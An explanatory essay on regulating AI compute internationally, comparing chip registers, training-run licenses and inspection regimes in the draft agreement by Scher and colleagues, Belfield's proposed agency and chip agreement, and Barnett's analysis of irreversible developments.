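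A memory limit makes it harder to divide a run among small sites. In the low-communication methods described earlier, each site normally holds the whole model, so its memory limits the size of the model it can help train. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. At 12 bytes per parameter, that is enough for about 107 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results. A limit on speed alone would be easier to get around. An operator could install 64 chips with the H100's memory but a quarter of its speed without exceeding the speed of 16 H100s. Their 5,120 gigabytes could hold a model with more than 400 billion parameters.

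Each participant in training Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet, needed at least eight B200 chips. Eight B200s have roughly the speed of 18 H100s and more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory, so every participant would have been over both limits. Future projects could use smaller machines, but they would then have to train smaller models or find a way to divide each copy of the model between sites.

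A run license would let the regulator track a training run that a developer divides among several operators. Each operator would refuse large unlicensed jobs and report the chip-hours used under each license, so that the regulator could add them up. Suppose a license allows 2 × 10^25 operations, and three operators report 5, 6 and 7 million H100-hours. At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, the 18 million hours come to about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 30 percent more than the license allows, which no operator could have discovered from its own records.

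The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's position, describes a similar system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the computing provider would check the notice before giving access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible and suggests it could lead to a licensing system for developers. It also warns that developers could rent data centers in other countries to avoid some controls.

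Licensing training runs depends on the chip register, because the regulator needs it to know which operators should be reporting. The facility license is still useful because it lets inspectors enter the building to check those reports.

### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues combine all these controls in a draft international agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. Their agreement would therefore stop development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

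The rules for a training run depend on its size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they need approval before they start, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The ban would cover far more than today's frontier models. Its threshold is a tenth of the one in the European Union's AI Act, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the agreement does not try to remove them, but it bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.

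To get approval for a mid-sized training run, a developer would have to show officials its code and data and estimate the computation it needed. Inspectors from both the United States and China would be at the site, and each would have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the developer used only methods from an approved list. The list would help enforce the agreement's limits on research, because an unfamiliar method in the code would be a sign that someone had been doing banned work.

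Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring them into declared facilities. It would register the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction, so nobody could report a working chip as scrap and keep it.

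This part of the plan is meant to recreate some of the advantages of a reactor site. Owners of large data centers could keep them where they are but would have to accept monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. With the chips in fewer places, inspectors could watch them continuously and governments could disable them if a country broke the agreement.

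Inspectors would measure power and network traffic, and could rerun declared work to check that it matched the operator's description. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would leave enough capacity to run models but not to train large ones. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues point to the IAEA, which watches nuclear material with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

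The threshold of 16 H100s is low enough to make large training runs impractical outside the declared sites. At 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Such small clusters would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty with those below 100. To find the smallest clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and police work, and rival governments would have to trust the results.

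*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training thresholds as Scher and colleagues' version. However, its definition of a cluster counts only computing capacity and omits the memory limit. It also treats a run as approved if officials do not respond within 30 days, while Scher and colleagues require written approval. The treaty draft would give most decisions to a council of 15 countries that votes by majority. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. Their version reflects which countries have most of the chips and companies, but a dispute between the two could block any decision.

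### An inspection agency backed by a chip agreement

Belfield's plan would let frontier training continue under supervision. Countries would first require developers to submit a risk assessment before a frontier run, and might later require approval. An International AI Agency would then develop common standards, check that countries followed them and help more countries benefit from AI. Like the IAEA, it would both promote a technology and work to prevent its misuse. It might eventually send inspectors into the largest data centers.

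A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate. Members would sell advanced chips in large quantities only to countries that the agency had found to comply with its standards. Belfield takes this idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries that have not accepted IAEA safeguards. The agreement would start from the existing American controls on chip exports, but a country that passed inspection could regain access.

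On its own, the agency could report a violation but would have little power to punish it. The chip agreement adds a punishment, withholding new chips, which could work quickly if a country needed new chips every year or two to stay competitive. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile for this reason. That argument is convincing for a country that wants to lead, but weaker for one that wants to reach a fixed level of capability, because old chips keep working and better algorithms reduce the number it needs.

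The plan also depends on a few allied countries controlling the supply of chips. In 2024 Belfield expected the agency to consist mainly of American allies, without China. Scher and colleagues note that China is developing its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. If China can make enough of them, other countries will have little influence over what it trains by refusing to sell it chips, and an agreement without China would leave out one of the two main developers.

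Belfield describes a gradual process that could take decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its model inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s. AI data centers are multiplying much faster than reactors did, so a similar delay would leave inspectors with a far larger job than they would have today. Belfield also acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or distributed training advanced, and both have happened to some extent since 2024.

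### What would put control out of reach

Barnett asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to, and how easily they could reverse each one. Political developments are the easiest to reverse, at least in principle. A country that refuses inspections today could accept them after a change of government or a serious accident. Chip-monitoring systems could also recover from some failures if engineers found and fixed the weakness.

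The spread of hardware is harder to reverse. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing. A hidden stock could be large enough for a dangerous training run even if it were a tiny share of the world total. Governments might make this worse by stockpiling chips before an agreement took effect, or by keeping them in military data centers that rivals could not inspect. Barnett also worries that chip production could spread to more countries, though controlling new chips would still be easier than finding those already sold.

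Barnett considers training a dangerous model as hard to undo as publishing a better algorithm. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model already places copies on many chips and saves more along the way, and the developer might secretly extract another. Governments would then have to control hardware that could run the model as well as hardware that could train one.

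The memory limit would help only with the largest models. A two-terabyte model would not fit on a cluster with 1,280 gigabytes of memory, but the weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, so someone could run one of those models on a cluster that needed no registration. A lower limit would cover such clusters but would also require licenses for many more small machines.

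Barnett recommends acting while the remaining options are easy to carry out. Governments could require new chips to prove their location in order to work, and encourage small customers to rent chips in the cloud instead of buying them. They could also limit the spread of chip-making equipment. None of these measures alone would stop AI development, but each would make it easier to stop later.

Barnett finds no clear point of no return for any of these developments, since nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare early, but it also makes the claim that time is running out hard to test. Barnett co-wrote the draft agreement and judges each development by whether it would undermine a plan of that kind. Governments that wanted only accident reports or liability rules would need much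 less information about chips.

### Objections to controlling hardware

Some critics doubt that nuclear institutions are a useful model. Belfield reports three of their arguments: countries disagree about the danger, AI is software without a physical form, and the IAEA has failed. He answers the first by saying that tests of AI models can produce evidence on which governments might agree. He answers the second by pointing to the power and equipment that training requires, but this reply doesn't cover finished models, which are still easy to copy. On the third, he says most assessments consider the IAEA a success. How reassuring that is depends on how many failures the world can tolerate. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it.

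Stricter controls would cost more. Registering chips and reporting transfers would mostly use records that companies already keep. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would be far more expensive. The five largest data centers have cost about $167 billion by Epoch AI's figures, and their owners could no longer use them to train better general models. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up useful technology, hurting industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead in AI. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that superintelligence is far away, could reject the ban and still support a register.

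Inspections would also expose secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as where chips are and how many a country has, could reveal strategically sensitive information. Companies have similar concerns about their code. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

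Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine data only under supervision and without taking any away. They would also allow checks to be less intrusive at military and intelligence sites. That concession makes an agreement easier to accept, but a rival government would most suspect a secret project at those sites. The UN board suggests that rivals could do their most sensitive computing in neutral data centers that they build and guard together. It also mentions hardware that could prove what a chip had computed without revealing the details. Expert estimates of what it would take to make this work between rival governments range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

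Under the plan, officials would track every large cluster, approve training runs and interview researchers, and they could use these powers to favor certain companies or silence critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider the alternative worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain power that nobody could challenge. Their argument depends on superintelligence being possible fairly soon, whereas officials would have the inspection powers from the first day. Scher and colleagues also recommend narrow legal limits on what officials may collect, which would be worth having whether or not their argument is right. Belfield expects complaints between countries like those about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many see as unfairly allowing only some countries to have a technology.

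States that don't join are the hardest problem for an agreement to stop AI development everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Their coalition would impose sanctions on outsiders and refuse to sell them chips, and it might eventually disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Barnett thinks this could include military force in extreme cases, but that leaders might not be willing to use it.

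A member could also leave the agreement and use the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, because a country that left might then need a decade or more to rebuild its industry. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and accepted that other governments would have less time to respond to a withdrawal.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and Barnett considers world leaders unlikely to accept intrusive inspections at present. Barnett is hopeful mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted close monitoring of nuclear sites despite deeply distrusting each other. Both papers suggest that the United States and China could begin by telling each other where their large data centers are. This would reveal little about the biggest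 sites that satellite images could not already show.
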